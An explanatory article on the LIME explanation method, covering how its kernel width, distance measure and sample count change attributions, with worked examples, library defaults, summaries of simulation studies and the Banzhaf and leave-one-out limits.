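# How LIME explanations depend on kernel width and sample count, and why they are hard to validate

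## How does LIME work, and what do its two main settings control?

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model. It makes many altered copies of the input, records the model's output for each copy, and fits a simple formula that approximates those outputs near the original input. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. Each shows how far a particular word, image patch or value range pushed the prediction up or down. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced the method in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) counted more than 21,000 papers that had cited it by January 2025.

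The black-box model is the trained model f whose prediction a user wants to explain. It is called a black box because LIME only gives it inputs and reads its outputs, so the same procedure works for a random forest, a neural network or a model behind a company's web interface. LIME fits a simple formula, the surrogate g, and each of its coefficients is an attribution. "Local" means that the surrogate has to match f only near one input. As Ribeiro and colleagues point out, a feature that matters across a whole dataset can be irrelevant to one case, and vice versa. In their opening example, a model predicts that a patient has flu. LIME lists sneezing and headache as support for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and a doctor can compare that list with medical knowledge.

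Ribeiro and colleagues developed LIME to help people decide whether to trust a classifier. Developers normally judge a classifier by its accuracy on examples held back from training, but Ribeiro and colleagues argued that this figure can mislead. They trained a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME's explanation of one post showed that the prediction was based on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples belonged to the atheism class. Readers of the explanation could see at once that the classifier had picked up a quirk of the dataset, which the accuracy figure did not reveal.

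### The algorithm

LIME first rewrites the input in terms a person can understand. The black-box model may work on three colour values per pixel, or on word embeddings (lists of numbers that stand for words). LIME represents the same input as a short vector x′ of ones, with one entry for each interpretable feature, such as a word or a patch of the image. A 1 means the feature is unchanged from the original input, and a 0 means LIME has removed or changed it.

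LIME makes an altered copy by randomly switching some of the ones to zeros. The 2016 version randomly chooses how many features to keep, with every number equally likely, and then randomly chooses which features. LIME makes N of these copies, where N is the sample count.

Each copy z′ is a row of zeros and ones, which the black-box model cannot take as input. LIME converts it to the corresponding real input z, for example the text without the missing words, and records f(z). For a classifier, f(z) is the probability of one chosen class, and LIME explains each class separately. The running time depends on N and on how long the black-box model takes to make a prediction. With N = 5,000, Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds on a laptop to explain a random forest of 1,000 trees. Explaining Google's Inception network, an image classifier, took around ten minutes.

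LIME then gives every copy a weight that falls with its distance D from the original input:

π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

This function is the kernel, and σ is the kernel width, which some papers call the bandwidth. An unaltered copy has weight 1, a copy at distance σ has weight 0.37, and a copy at distance 2σ has weight 0.02. When the width is small, only the closest copies influence the fit. As it increases, more distant copies gain weight until all copies count almost equally.

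The last step is to fit the surrogate. In general form, LIME looks for the model g, within a family G of simple models, that minimises

L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g)

Here L measures how badly g matches f near x, and Ω measures how complicated g is. The 2016 paper allows decision trees and other simple models for G but uses linear ones, with this weighted squared loss:

L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

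Inside the bracket, the black-box model takes the altered input z itself, while the surrogate takes only the zeros and ones of z′.

For Ω, Ribeiro and colleagues set a hard limit of K features with nonzero coefficients. Finding the best K features exactly is intractable, so they select K features using Lasso, a form of regression that drives weak coefficients to zero, and then fit those K by weighted least squares. The LIME library, the software that accompanies the paper, has slightly different defaults. For K up to 6, it adds features one at a time, each time choosing the one that improves the fit most. For larger K, it fits all the features together and keeps the K with the largest weights. It then fits the selected features with ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients slightly toward zero. The library also returns the R² of the fit, the share of the variation in the black-box outputs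 that the surrogate reproduces. This is the usual measure of local fidelity, which is how closely the surrogate matches the black-box model on the weighted samples.

### Tables, text and images

What it means to switch a feature off depends on the type of data.

Text is the simplest case, because LIME just deletes words. By default it deletes every occurrence of a word at once, but if the classifier depends on word order, the user can have LIME insert a placeholder instead. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *LIME* gives the example of a YouTube comment that reads "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)". The black-box model, a deep decision tree, gives a spam probability of 0.99 to the altered copies that keep "channel!" and 0.17 to those that lose it, so LIME gives "channel!" a large attribution and the other listed words zero.

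For images, LIME first divides the picture into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. An image classifier needs a value for every pixel, so LIME "removes" a patch by filling it with a substitute colour, called the reference value. Ribeiro and colleagues used grey, while the library uses each patch's own mean colour unless the user chooses another. These choices test the black-box model differently. A patch of clear sky filled with its mean colour still looks like sky, so switching it "off" may change nothing, whereas a grey block in the same place visibly alters the image.

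LIME's sampling procedure is most complicated for tabular data. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) describe the default version in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*. LIME divides each numeric feature into four bins at the quartiles of the training data. To make a sample, it picks a bin at random for each feature, then draws a value from a normal distribution truncated to that bin, using the mean and variance of the training values there. The interpretable feature is 1 if the sampled value falls in the same bin as the original value and 0 otherwise. Garreau and von Luxburg describe the choice of bin as uniform, but the library's code draws bins in proportion to their frequency in the training data, which is nearly equivalent for quartiles.

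In the iris dataset, a standard teaching set of flower measurements, the quartile bins for petal length are up to 1.60 cm, 1.60 to 4.35, 4.35 to 5.10, and above 5.10. For a flower with a 5.0 cm petal, LIME codes a sample at 4.4 cm as unchanged and a sample at 5.2 cm as changed, although 5.2 is much closer to 5.0. The black-box model still receives 4.4 or 5.2. The attribution then applies to the statement "petal length is between 4.35 and 5.10" rather than to petal length itself. Garreau and von Luxburg show that the explanation therefore depends only on which bins the input falls into, so it stays the same while the input moves within its bins and can change completely when the input crosses a boundary.

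If a user turns the binning off, LIME samples each numeric feature from a normal distribution, by default centred on the feature's mean in the training data and not on the input being explained. Molnar's *LIME* chapter calls this problematic, but also notes that it makes the samples more likely to include some that the black-box model classifies differently from that input, which LIME needs to learn an explanation.

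Deleting, painting over and redrawing features all remove information that a model normally has. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, distinguish three ways to do this. The first sets the feature to a fixed baseline value, as LIME does with image patches. The second draws a replacement from the feature's overall distribution, which is close to what LIME does with tables. The third draws a replacement that fits the values of the remaining features, but this is harder to estimate and LIME does not attempt it. As a result, LIME can combine values that never occur together, and it includes the black-box model's outputs for these combinations in the fit like any others.

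### A case worked by hand

Suppose a black-box model estimates the probability that a review is positive, and the whole review is "not good". The two words are the interpretable features, and keeping or removing each one gives four possible versions of the text. LIME queries the model once on each version and uses a kernel width of σ = 1. It measures a version's distance from the original review as the Euclidean distance between their rows of zeros and ones, which is the square root of the number of words removed. The model's outputs are invented for the example.

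| Version | "not" | "good" | Output f | Distance D | Weight exp(−D²) | Surrogate g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| not good | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| not | 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| good | 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| (empty) | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.41 | 0.14 | 0.82 |

The surrogate has an intercept and one coefficient per word. Lin and colleagues give the general solution of this kind of fit, without the ridge penalty, as β = (ZᵀWZ)⁻¹ZᵀWv. Z holds the zeros and ones with an added column of ones for the intercept, W holds the weights on its diagonal, and v holds the black-box outputs. With the numbers above it yields

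g = 0.82 − 0.54 · "not" − 0.04 · "good"

so LIME reports that "not" counts strongly against a positive rating and that "good" counts very slightly against it.

With two words the fit reduces to an average that anyone can check. Adding "good" changes the output by 0.20 − 0.40 = −0.20 when "not" is present, and by 0.90 − 0.50 = +0.40 when "not" is absent. The coefficient of "good" is a weighted average of these two effects:

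(1 × (−0.20) + 0.37 × 0.40) / (1 + 0.37) = −0.04

The effect measured with "not" present has weight 1, because it compares the original text with its nearest neighbour. The effect measured with "not" removed has weight 0.37, because both texts it compares are one deletion further from the original. For "not" itself, the same weighted average combines −0.70 and −0.10 into −0.54.

Doubling the kernel width to σ = 2 raises the weight of a version with one word removed from 0.37 to 0.78. The coefficient of "good" becomes (−0.20 + 0.78 × 0.40) / 1.78 = +0.06, so the word now counts in favour of a positive rating, even though the black-box model and its four outputs have not changed. In this model, "good" raises the score on its own and lowers it after "not". The surrogate has only one coefficient for "good", so it takes a weighted average of the two effects, and the kernel width determines the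 weights.

The sample count doesn't matter in this example because LIME queried every possible version. A text with twenty distinct words has 2²⁰ versions, about a million, and 5,000 samples cover less than half a per cent of them. LIME then sums the loss over a random selection of versions, so rerunning it with a different random seed gives somewhat different attributions. Roughly speaking, the kernel width determines which quantity LIME estimates, and the sample count determines how precise the estimate is.

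### The default settings

Most users never set either number, so the library's defaults matter a good deal. The documentation of the LIME library, read together with its code, gives these:

| Data type | Kernel width | Distance measure | Sample count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | 0.75 × √(number of features) | Euclidean | 5,000 |
| Text | 25 | cosine, multiplied by 100 | 5,000 |
| Images | 0.25 | cosine | 1,000 |

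Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It equals 1 − √s between the full row of ones and a copy that keeps a share s of the features. The library uses cosine distance for images, although the 2016 paper suggests Euclidean distance for them.

For tables, LIME's default kernel width is 0.75 times the square root of the number of features. The original Python version sets it in the source file *lime tabular* with the line `kernel_width = np.sqrt(training_data.shape[1]) * .75`, where `shape[1]` is the number of columns. The R version's code has the same rule. Molnar's *LIME* chapter gives this formula correctly, but other published accounts differ. *LIME and Neighborhood*, a chapter on LIME's limitations, incorrectly gives the plain square root for the R version. Others put the 0.75 inside the square root or give a flat 0.75.

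The difference can be large. With 16 features, the correct rule gives a width of 3, putting the 0.75 inside the square root gives 3.46, leaving it out gives 4, and the last reading fixes the width at 0.75. If all 16 features in a sample have moved to another bin, the library's kernel gives that sample a weight of 0.41 at the correct width, and 0.51 and 0.61 at the next two. At a width of 0.75 the weight is less than one millionth, so anyone who uses that fixed width to reproduce a published result is effectively running a different method.

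For binned data, the default width is so broad that LIME never disregards a sample for being too far away. The squared Euclidean distance is the number of features that changed bin, so the default width gives a sample with every feature changed a weight of 0.41, whether the table has 5 columns or 500. A typical sample changes about three-quarters of its features and has a weight of about 0.51. Neither the documentation nor the 2016 paper explains the constant in the default width, and Molnar asks in his chapter, "where does the 0.75 even come from?"

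Kernel formulas also differ by a factor of 2 in the exponent. Ribeiro and colleagues write the kernel as exp(−D²/σ²), and Knab and colleagues repeat that form as the standard one. The code in *lime tabular* takes the square root of this expression, which gives exp(−D²/(2 · width²)). Garreau and von Luxburg use the code's form, writing it as exp(−‖1 − z‖²/(2ν²)), with ν for the width. The two forms describe the same family of curves, but a width of 3 in the library corresponds to σ = 3√2, or about 4.24, in the 2016 formula. Comparing widths across papers therefore requires checking which form each paper uses.

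A kernel width can also be interpreted only alongside its distance measure. The defaults for text and images, 25 and 0.25, are equivalent because the text code multiplies the cosine distance by 100 before applying the kernel. In both cases, a copy that keeps half of its features has a weight of about 0.50. Using the text default for images, or the reverse, gives very different weights. DIANNA's *lime_image*, a wrapper around the library's image explainer, has a default width of 25. With the explainer's unscaled cosine distance, which never exceeds 1 here, that width gives every sample a weight above 0.999, so the kernel has practically no effect. DEEL's *Lime*, a separate implementation, combines a width of 45 with Euclidean distance and only 150 samples. In the R version, whose manual tidymodels hosts, the default for tabular data is Gower distance, a measure for data that mix numbers and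 categories. The R code converts that distance into a weight without the exponential kernel, so changing the kernel width has no effect unless the user also changes the distance measure.

The neighbourhood, meaning the region around the input that matters in the fit, depends on where the samples fall as well as on the kernel width and distance measure. For images, the library switches each superpixel on or off at random with equal probability, so almost every sample is missing about half of the picture. In a picture with 50 superpixels, only about one sample in 84,000 has ten or fewer switched off, and LIME draws 1,000 samples by default. A narrower kernel can increase the relative weight of the least altered samples, but it cannot add samples closer to the original.

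## How does an explanation change when the kernel width changes?

In the review "not good", doubling the kernel width reversed the sign of the coefficient for "good", because the word has opposite effects with and without "not". The same reversal can happen with a single numeric feature if the black-box model's response to it is curved. The example below shows this with an exact solution, so random sampling does not affect the result.

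### A curve with a different slope at every width

Suppose LIME is explaining the output of a black-box model with one feature, f(x) = x³ − 3x, at x = 0. The curve rises until x = −1, falls until x = 1, then rises ever more steeply. The samples lie evenly and densely along the x-axis, and the kernel is exp(−x²/2s²), the form used in the LIME library's code, where s is the kernel width. The surrogate is a straight line whose slope is the attribution of x.

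The curve takes opposite values at x and −x, so the best line passes through the origin. Weighted least squares then gives its slope as the weighted average of x · f(x) divided by the weighted average of x². The kernel has the shape of a normal curve with standard deviation s. Under such weights x² averages s² and x⁴ averages 3s⁴, so

slope = (3s⁴ − 3s²) / s² = 3s² − 3

The weighted R² of the line follows from the same averages and equals 3(s² − 1)² / (5s⁴ − 6s² + 3).

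| Kernel width s | Slope | Weighted R² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.97 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | −2.25 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | +9 | 0.46 |
| 3 | +24 | 0.54 |

Each of these slopes is correct for its kernel width, because it belongs to the line that best fits the curve under that width's weights. The curve's slope at x is 3x² − 3, and the weighted average of that slope is 3s² − 3, the same as the slope of the fitted line. The attribution is therefore the curve's weighted average slope across the neighbourhood. By Stein's lemma, this holds for any smooth curve under normal-shaped weights. At s = 0.5, about 95% of the weight lies between −1 and 1, where the curve falls. At s = 2, only 38% does, and the steep rises on either side outweigh the fall. At s = 1, the rises and falls cancel, so the explanation gives x no effect, even though x is the only feature the model uses.

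Which slope is useful depends on the reader's question. A reader who wants to know what a slight increase in x would do needs the −3, while one who wants to know whether large values of x generally go with large outputs needs a positive number. The explanation contains only the coefficient, so a reader who does not know the width cannot tell which question it answers. R² does not show which width suits the question either. As the width grows, R² drops from 1 to 0 and then climbs towards 0.6, so a search for the highest R² among widths of 1 and above would select the widest one available.

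Molnar's *LIME* chapter plots a similar case, in which three kernel widths give three different lines for the same prediction at x = 1.6. Molnar asks whether the true local effect there is negative, positive or absent. The *LIME* page in the documentation of eli5, a separate Python implementation, warns that neighbourhoods of different sizes can produce opposite explanations.

### Simulations with known slopes

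Philipp Kopper's chapter *LIME and Neighborhood* covers trained models, several features and random sampling, which the cubic example leaves out. Kopper used the R version of LIME but switched off binning and chose Euclidean distance, so the widths below refer to distances between feature values and are not comparable with the default width for binned tables.

In the simplest simulation, one feature has a wave-like effect on the target and a second feature is pure noise. Kopper trained a random forest on these data and explained a prediction at a point where the wave slopes downwards. A kernel width of 0.08 gave a line with intercept 60 and slope −4.5, which follows the curve closely at that point. A width of 2 gave an average intercept of −2.84 and an average slope of 0.64, so the slope changed sign, as it does in the cubic example. Widths of 0.05 and 0.1 also gave good local lines, widths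 of 0.5 or more gave a line that describes the whole dataset, and widths of 0.25 and 0.3 gave lines between the two. At a second point, where the wave slopes upwards, the explanations also moved towards a global line as the width increased.

Kopper then simulated three datasets with three correlated features each. In the first, the target is a linear function of the features, with coefficients 4, −3 and 5, and the black-box model is an ordinary linear regression. With very small widths, LIME did not recover the coefficients at all. Every larger width Kopper tried, including very large ones, gave nearly the correct coefficients.

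In the second dataset, one feature has a slope of 5 when its value is below 5, and no effect above that. The other two have constant slopes of −4 and 3. Kopper used multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS) as the black-box model, which join straight-line pieces and can reproduce such a function exactly. LIME recovered the first feature's local slope only at widths between about 0.1 and 0.7, and the upper limit varied from one observation to the next. At larger widths, the attribution moved towards 2.5, the average of 5 and 0. That value is half the feature's real effect for observations below the threshold, and a substantial attribution for observations above it, where the feature has no effect.

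In this example, bias sets the upper limit on usable kernel widths, while sampling noise sets the lower limit. Kopper fitted 100 explanations at each width and plotted the 95% intervals of the coefficients. The intervals were extremely wide at kernel widths below 0.1 and shrank to an acceptable size only above that.

The third dataset has two thresholds instead of one. One feature's slope is −4 up to a value of 4, 3 between 4 and 6, and −3 above 6. The same pattern appeared, but the range of good widths was much narrower. This fits the cubic example, because a widening neighbourhood reaches a different slope sooner when the curve turns more often. Kopper knew the true slopes in these simulations and could see the good range on a plot. On real bicycle-rental data, many observations showed no clear range of good widths.

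### What happens on real data

In *S-LIME*, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) used LIME to explain a random forest trained on the wine classification dataset, which has 13 measurements per wine. They switched off binning and limited each explanation to four features. For one wine, they compared kernel widths of 0.1, 0.75 and 100. At 0.1 every coefficient was zero, and the features ranked differently at 0.75 than at 100. In the two cases where they plotted fit against kernel width, the surrogate never accounted for more than 60% of the variation in the black-box outputs.

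At a width of 0.1, the surrogate has in effect one data point to fit, which is not enough to determine slopes. This explains the zeros, even though a smaller neighbourhood ought to be easier to approximate with a line. Gaudel and colleagues plotted the weights and found nearly all of the weight on the explained wine itself. Without binning, LIME measures distance in standard deviations of the features. With the library's kernel and a width of 0.1, a sample at distance 1 has a weight of exp(−50), or about 2 × 10⁻²². With 13 features, fewer than one sample in 200,000 falls even that close.

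Why the slopes come out as zero, and not as arbitrary numbers, follows from the ridge penalty. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *BayLIME*, analysed a version of LIME in which the user can supply a prior guess μ₀ for each coefficient. For one standardised feature and N samples that all have the same weight w, their estimate simplifies to

coefficient = [λ / (λ + αwN)] · μ₀ + [αwN / (λ + αwN)] · β

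where β is the ordinary least-squares estimate, λ expresses confidence in the prior guess and α expresses the precision of the data. Ridge regression corresponds to a prior guess of zero. With λ = α = 1 and 5,000 samples of weight 0.5, the data keep 99.96% of the say and the penalty is negligible. If each sample has a weight of one millionth, the data keep only 0.5%, and the coefficient is close to zero whatever the black-box model does. A null explanation at a very small width is therefore no evidence that the features are unimportant.

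Gaudel and colleagues describe a kernel width of 0.75 as LIME's setting for tables, but the library's default for 13 features is 2.70. At distance 3.6, about as close as a typical sample gets in 13 dimensions, a sample's weight is 0.41 at the default width and about 0.00001 at 0.75. Their explanation at 0.75 therefore relies on far fewer samples than one at the default width would, and some of the change in ranking between 0.75 and 100 may be sampling noise.

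Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, tested a much smaller change in kernel width on a larger set of predictions. They trained a random forest on 80% of the German credit dataset, which has 1,000 loan cases and 20 features, and explained its predictions on the rest. They first set the kernel width to the median distance between data points, a common rule of thumb, and then to half of that. Both widths look reasonable, but halving the width changed the sign of 20% of the coefficients. They do not report how many signs change when LIME runs again at the same width, and coefficients close to zero can flip by chance, so the effect of the width alone is probably smaller than 20%.

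In *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) measured how well LIME's surrogate fits at six widths, using five datasets and three types of black-box model. For each explanation, they drew 50,000 new samples from a neighbourhood of the chosen width and calculated the root mean squared error (RMSE) between the surrogate's probabilities and the black-box model's. The table gives the average RMSE for two of the datasets.

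| Kernel width | Wine, random forest | Wine, naive Bayes | Liver, random forest | Liver, naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.041 | 0.009 | 0.209 | 0.047 |
| 0.3 | 0.118 | 0.044 | 0.257 | 0.449 |
| 0.5 | 0.185 | 0.103 | 0.122 | 0.296 |
| 1.0 | 0.156 | 0.258 | 0.104 | 0.088 |
| LIME default (2.70 for wine, 2.49 for liver) | 0.376 | 0.652 | 0.187 | 0.025 |
| 4.0 | 0.545 | 0.848 | 0.348 | 0.023 |

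On most datasets the error grows with the width, as the curvature argument predicts. But for the liver data with naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, the error peaks at 0.3 and falls almost to zero at the widest settings, probably because the model's output is nearly constant far from the data, which makes a wide neighbourhood easy to fit. For the random forest on the same data, the error is lowest at a middle width.

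The very large errors at wide settings come partly from curvature and partly from testing the surrogate far from the samples it was fitted to. LIME spreads its samples like the training data, whatever the kernel width, but the test samples spread out as the width grows. At a width of 4 with 13 standardised features, the test samples lie around 14 units from the explained wine and LIME's own samples around 4 or 5, so the test probably measures extrapolation. LIME's error on the wine data reaches 0.848, although a surrogate that predicted 0.5 everywhere could never be wrong by more than 0.5. LEMON, a variant of LIME that draws its samples from the neighbourhood itself, has an error of 0.282 in the same setting.

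The small errors at narrow widths can also mislead, because the black-box output barely changes over a tiny region and a surrogate that predicts a constant will have a low RMSE there. A width of 0.1 can therefore look excellent on the wine data in Shrestha and colleagues' table and still produce the empty explanation that Gaudel and colleagues found. The eli5 documentation warns more generally that a high score may only mean that the neighbourhood is too small to be interesting.

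### Width combined with bins and distance measures

The kernel acts on distances, which depend on how LIME encodes the features. Two studies varied the kernel width together with part of that encoding.

Bladen, Cutler and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations*, simulated 400 observations with three features spread evenly between −1 and 1. The target is 1 if v₁ and v₂ are both above −1/3, and 0 otherwise, while v₃ has no effect. When v₂ is below −1/3, the target is 0 regardless of v₁, so v₁ should have no importance there. They trained a random forest on the data and explained it with the R version of LIME, changing the number of bins to ten per feature and leaving the other settings at their defaults. LIME gave v₁ about the same importance on both sides of the v₂ threshold. Where v₂ was below −1/3, v₁'s importance averaged 0.41 on a scale where the largest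 importance is 1.

The weighted average from the "not good" example explains this result. Two-thirds of the samples have v₂ above −1/3. If all samples count equally, the surrogate gives v₁ two-thirds of the effect it has in that region for every observation, including those where v₁ has no effect. A narrower kernel puts more weight on samples that leave v₂ unchanged, so the attribution comes closer to the effect of v₁ at the observation's v₂ value.

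Bladen and colleagues then tried five widths, from 0.2 to 3.2 times the median distance between data points, with different numbers of bins. Smaller widths recovered the dependence on v₂ more clearly, and using fewer bins modestly reduced the scatter of the attributions. They could recognise the better settings only because they had built this dependence into the data, and they point out that users normally lack this knowledge.

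The distance measure can matter as much as the width. *The metric-aware kernel-width choice for LIME* (Barrera-Vicent, Paluzo-Hidalgo and Gutiérrez-Naranjo, 2023) compared Euclidean with Manhattan distance. On rows of zeros and ones, Manhattan distance counts the features that changed, so with n features it can reach n, while Euclidean distance can reach only √n. A width of 0.75√n is therefore 75% of the largest Euclidean distance, but only a small fraction of the largest Manhattan distance when n is large.

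They trained random forests on synthetic datasets with 10, 20, 30 and 40 features, and on a breast-cancer dataset with 30. They measured stability with an index that runs LIME repeatedly and checks whether the confidence intervals of each coefficient overlap, with 100 as the best score. The breast-cancer results were these:

| Distance measure | Kernel width | Stability index |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 0.75 × √n | 99.39 |
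| Manhattan | 0.75 × √n | 9.48 |
| Manhattan | 0.75 × n | 99.35 |

Changing the distance measure without adjusting the kernel width destroyed the stability, and rescaling the width restored it. Rescaling also reduced the average difference between a feature's rank under Manhattan distance and its rank under Euclidean distance from 8.69 places to 0.19, out of 30. The synthetic datasets led to the same conclusion.

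The collapse comes from the weights. With Euclidean distance and the default width, a typical sample has a weight of about 0.51. With Manhattan distance and the same width, its weight is about 0.0000003, so the few samples with the fewest changes determine the fit. Rescaling the width raises the weight to about 0.61. The low score is therefore weak evidence about Manhattan distance itself, because Barrera-Vicent and colleagues had in effect compared a wide neighbourhood with a very narrow one.

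Kopper also tested the R version's default Gower distance, which ignores the kernel width, on the dataset with two thresholds. With this distance, LIME missed the true local slopes and behaved like a global surrogate. This may also partly explain why LIME failed to detect the AND gate at the R version's default settings.

### Which models are insensitive to the width?

The clearest case is a black-box model f that is linear in the same features that the surrogate uses. The surrogate can then copy f exactly, with zero error at every sample. The weighted error is therefore zero at any kernel width, so no width gives a better answer than another, as Kopper's linear simulation showed. That simulation still needed a minimum width because enough samples must have a noticeable weight to determine the coefficients and to outweigh any penalty on their size.

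With on/off features and enough samples, LIME finds the same coefficients at every kernel width for a larger class of models, the additive ones. An additive model's output is a sum of separate effects, one per feature, and each effect can have any shape. An on/off feature has only two values, and a straight line fits any two points, so the model's average output at each combination of zeros and ones is exactly linear in those zeros and ones. For tabular data, each coefficient is the feature's average effect inside the original bin minus its average effect across the other bins.

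In text, images and binned tables, the attributions therefore depend on the width only when the model contains interactions, apart from the effects of sampling noise and the ridge penalty. "Not good" and the AND gate both contain an interaction. The cubic model cannot, because it has only one feature, so its attribution is sensitive to the width only when that feature is not binned.

In the cubic example, however, binning only moves the arbitrary choice to the bin boundaries. If the training data are spread evenly between −2 and 2, the quartile boundaries are −1, 0 and 1. If LIME also draws values evenly within each bin, the attribution is +1.67 for a point just below 0 and −1.67 for a point just above it, at every kernel width.

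Garreau and von Luxburg proved related results for the default tabular version. With many samples, the explanation of a linear model is proportional to the model's coefficients, and a feature that the model does not use gets a coefficient of zero, up to sampling noise. Their earlier paper, *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), analyzes a version of LIME that still bins the features but computes the weights from distances between the actual values. In that version, the width affects the size of the coefficients even for a linear model, and some widths can set the coefficient of an important feature to zero. This happens because the kernel also weights the values within and across the bins. For a bin in the middle of the range, the weighted average of the values outside it can equal the average inside, which makes the coefficient zero. Garreau and von Luxburg advise against reading much into the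 size of the coefficients.

A user can rarely tell in advance whether a black-box model is close to additive around a particular input. *Green LIME* (2025) notes that a highly non-linear model needs a small width, but that choosing a reasonable width is difficult, if not impossible, when the model's shape is unclear. One width may not suit a whole dataset. In experiments with LIME and their own variant of it, Gaudel and colleagues explained how a deep neural network classified star-brightness curves. The best-fitting widths for three curves were 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02, a two-hundredfold difference. For a logistic regression on the same data, the same widths were best for all three curves.

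Changing the explanation method itself can also reduce sensitivity to kernel width. Zhao and colleagues measured this sensitivity by drawing 5,000 random pairs of kernel widths, dividing the distance between the two explanations by the difference between the two widths, and taking the median ratio. Without prior information, their Bayesian version of LIME was about as sensitive as ordinary LIME. It became clearly less sensitive when they supplied prior guesses taken from explanations of similar inputs, because that part of the estimate does not depend on the kernel. A wrong guess would also reduce sensitivity, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a bad prior could make an explanation "consistently and robustly bad".

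## What does LIME compute at very small and very large widths?

With on/off features, a LIME coefficient averages a feature's effect over many altered versions of the input, and the kernel width determines how much each version counts. For some sampling rules, this average has an exact formula. The formula reduces to leave-one-out at very small widths and to the Banzhaf value at very large widths, both of which are attribution methods older than LIME.

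### A formula for on/off features

Suppose LIME keeps each feature independently with probability 1/2 and gives a sample with k removed features the weight exp(−k/σ²), which is the 2016 kernel with Euclidean distance.

The weight is a product. Each removed feature multiplies it by exp(−1/σ²), and each kept feature multiplies it by 1. Weighting the samples therefore has the same effect as tossing a biased coin that keeps each feature with probability

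q = 1 / (1 + exp(−1/σ²))

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) takes the same step in reverse. It defines LIME as drawing samples from the kernel itself, then recovers the usual fair draws with weights by importance sampling, a standard correction for sampling from a distribution other than the intended one.

The biased tosses are still independent, so the presence of one feature carries no information about another. In a regression on independent on/off features, each coefficient is a simple difference between two averages:

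coefficient of j = (mean of f with j present) − (mean of f with j absent)

In both averages, every other feature is present with probability q. The formula assumes unlimited samples and no ridge penalty.

Suppose a black-box model has two features and computes f = 3·z₁·z₂ − 2·z₁. Its average output is 3q − 2 when z₁ is present and 0 when z₁ is absent, so the coefficient of z₁ is 3q − 2. The same calculation gives 3q for z₂.

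| Kernel width σ | q | Coefficient of z₁ | Coefficient of z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 1.00 | +1.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | +0.95 | 2.95 |
| 1 | 0.73 | +0.19 | 2.19 |
| 1.20 | 0.67 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.56 | −0.31 | 1.69 |
| very large | 0.50 | −0.50 | 1.50 |

The coefficient of z₁ changes sign at q = 2/3, where σ = 1/√(ln 2), or about 1.20. This corresponds to a width of 0.85 in the library's form of the kernel. In the review "not good", the formula gives "good" a coefficient of 0.4 − 0.6q, which is −0.04 at σ = 1, as before, and also changes sign at about σ = 1.20.

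With d features, the coefficient is a polynomial in q of degree at most d − 1, so it can cross zero up to d − 1 times as the width grows. A user who finds the same sign at two widths cannot rule out the opposite sign in between.

### Leave-one-out and the Banzhaf value

As the width shrinks, q approaches 1 and all the other features stay in place. The coefficient becomes

f(all features) − f(all features except j)

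This is the leave-one-out attribution, also known as occlusion. It measures what happens when only feature j disappears from the original input.

As the width grows, q approaches 1/2, and every combination of the other features counts equally. The coefficient becomes the Banzhaf value:

(1 / 2^(d−1)) · Σ [f(S with j) − f(S)]

The sum runs over all 2^(d−1) sets S of the other features. John Banzhaf introduced this kind of average in the 1960s to study weighted voting. In a voting model, f is 1 for a coalition that wins and 0 for one that loses. If an extra supporter never turns a win into a loss, the value for voter j is the share of coalitions of the other voters in which j decides the outcome.

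*Explaining by Removing* (2020) proves that least squares with equal weights on all subsets gives exactly the Banzhaf values. The proof uses the Banzhaf values as coefficients, adds a suitable intercept, and checks that every partial derivative of the loss is zero. The paper credits the result to Hammer and Holzman (1992), but according to *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024), they covered only yes/no games in which adding a player never turns a yes into a no. *Kernel Banzhaf* proves a regression result for all games and uses it to estimate Banzhaf values from a small number of subsets. LIME does much the same when its kernel width is very large and it includes each feature independently with probability 1/2.

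The two limits differ greatly in how they respond to small errors in the model's outputs. Lin and colleagues compared attribution methods that average a feature's effects with weights that depend only on how many other features are present. They treated the outputs for all 2^d subsets of the d features as one vector and compared how far the attributions can move with how far that vector moves, both in Euclidean distance. The ratio is at most 1/2^(d/2−1) for the Banzhaf value (the large-width limit), the lowest in this class, and √(d+1) for leave-one-out (the small-width limit), the highest. With ten features, these bounds are about 0.06 and 3.3.

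The Banzhaf value is less sensitive to scattered errors because it averages over all 1,024 outputs, so the errors largely cancel, while the ten leave-one-out attributions depend on only 11 outputs. This advantage disappears if an adversary can shift every output by the same amount, choosing the direction for each that does the most harm. Lin and colleagues give the two methods the same bound in that case.

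### What the theory shows for tables

Garreau and von Luxburg proved that, as the sample count grows, the coefficients of tabular LIME approach a fixed vector β. They assume that

- the black-box model is bounded and all its features are continuous;
- the explained input lies within the range of the bins, and LIME chooses bins uniformly;
- LIME fits all the features by weighted least squares, with no feature selection and no ridge penalty.

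For d features, p bins per feature and a width of ν in the library's kernel, their formula is

c = 1/p + (1 − 1/p) · exp(−1/(2ν²))

β_j = c^(−d) · { −[pc / (pc − 1)] · E[π f(x)] + [p²c² / (pc − 1)] · E[π z_j f(x)] }

Here π is a sample's weight, z_j is 1 if feature j stays in its original bin and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over LIME's random samples.

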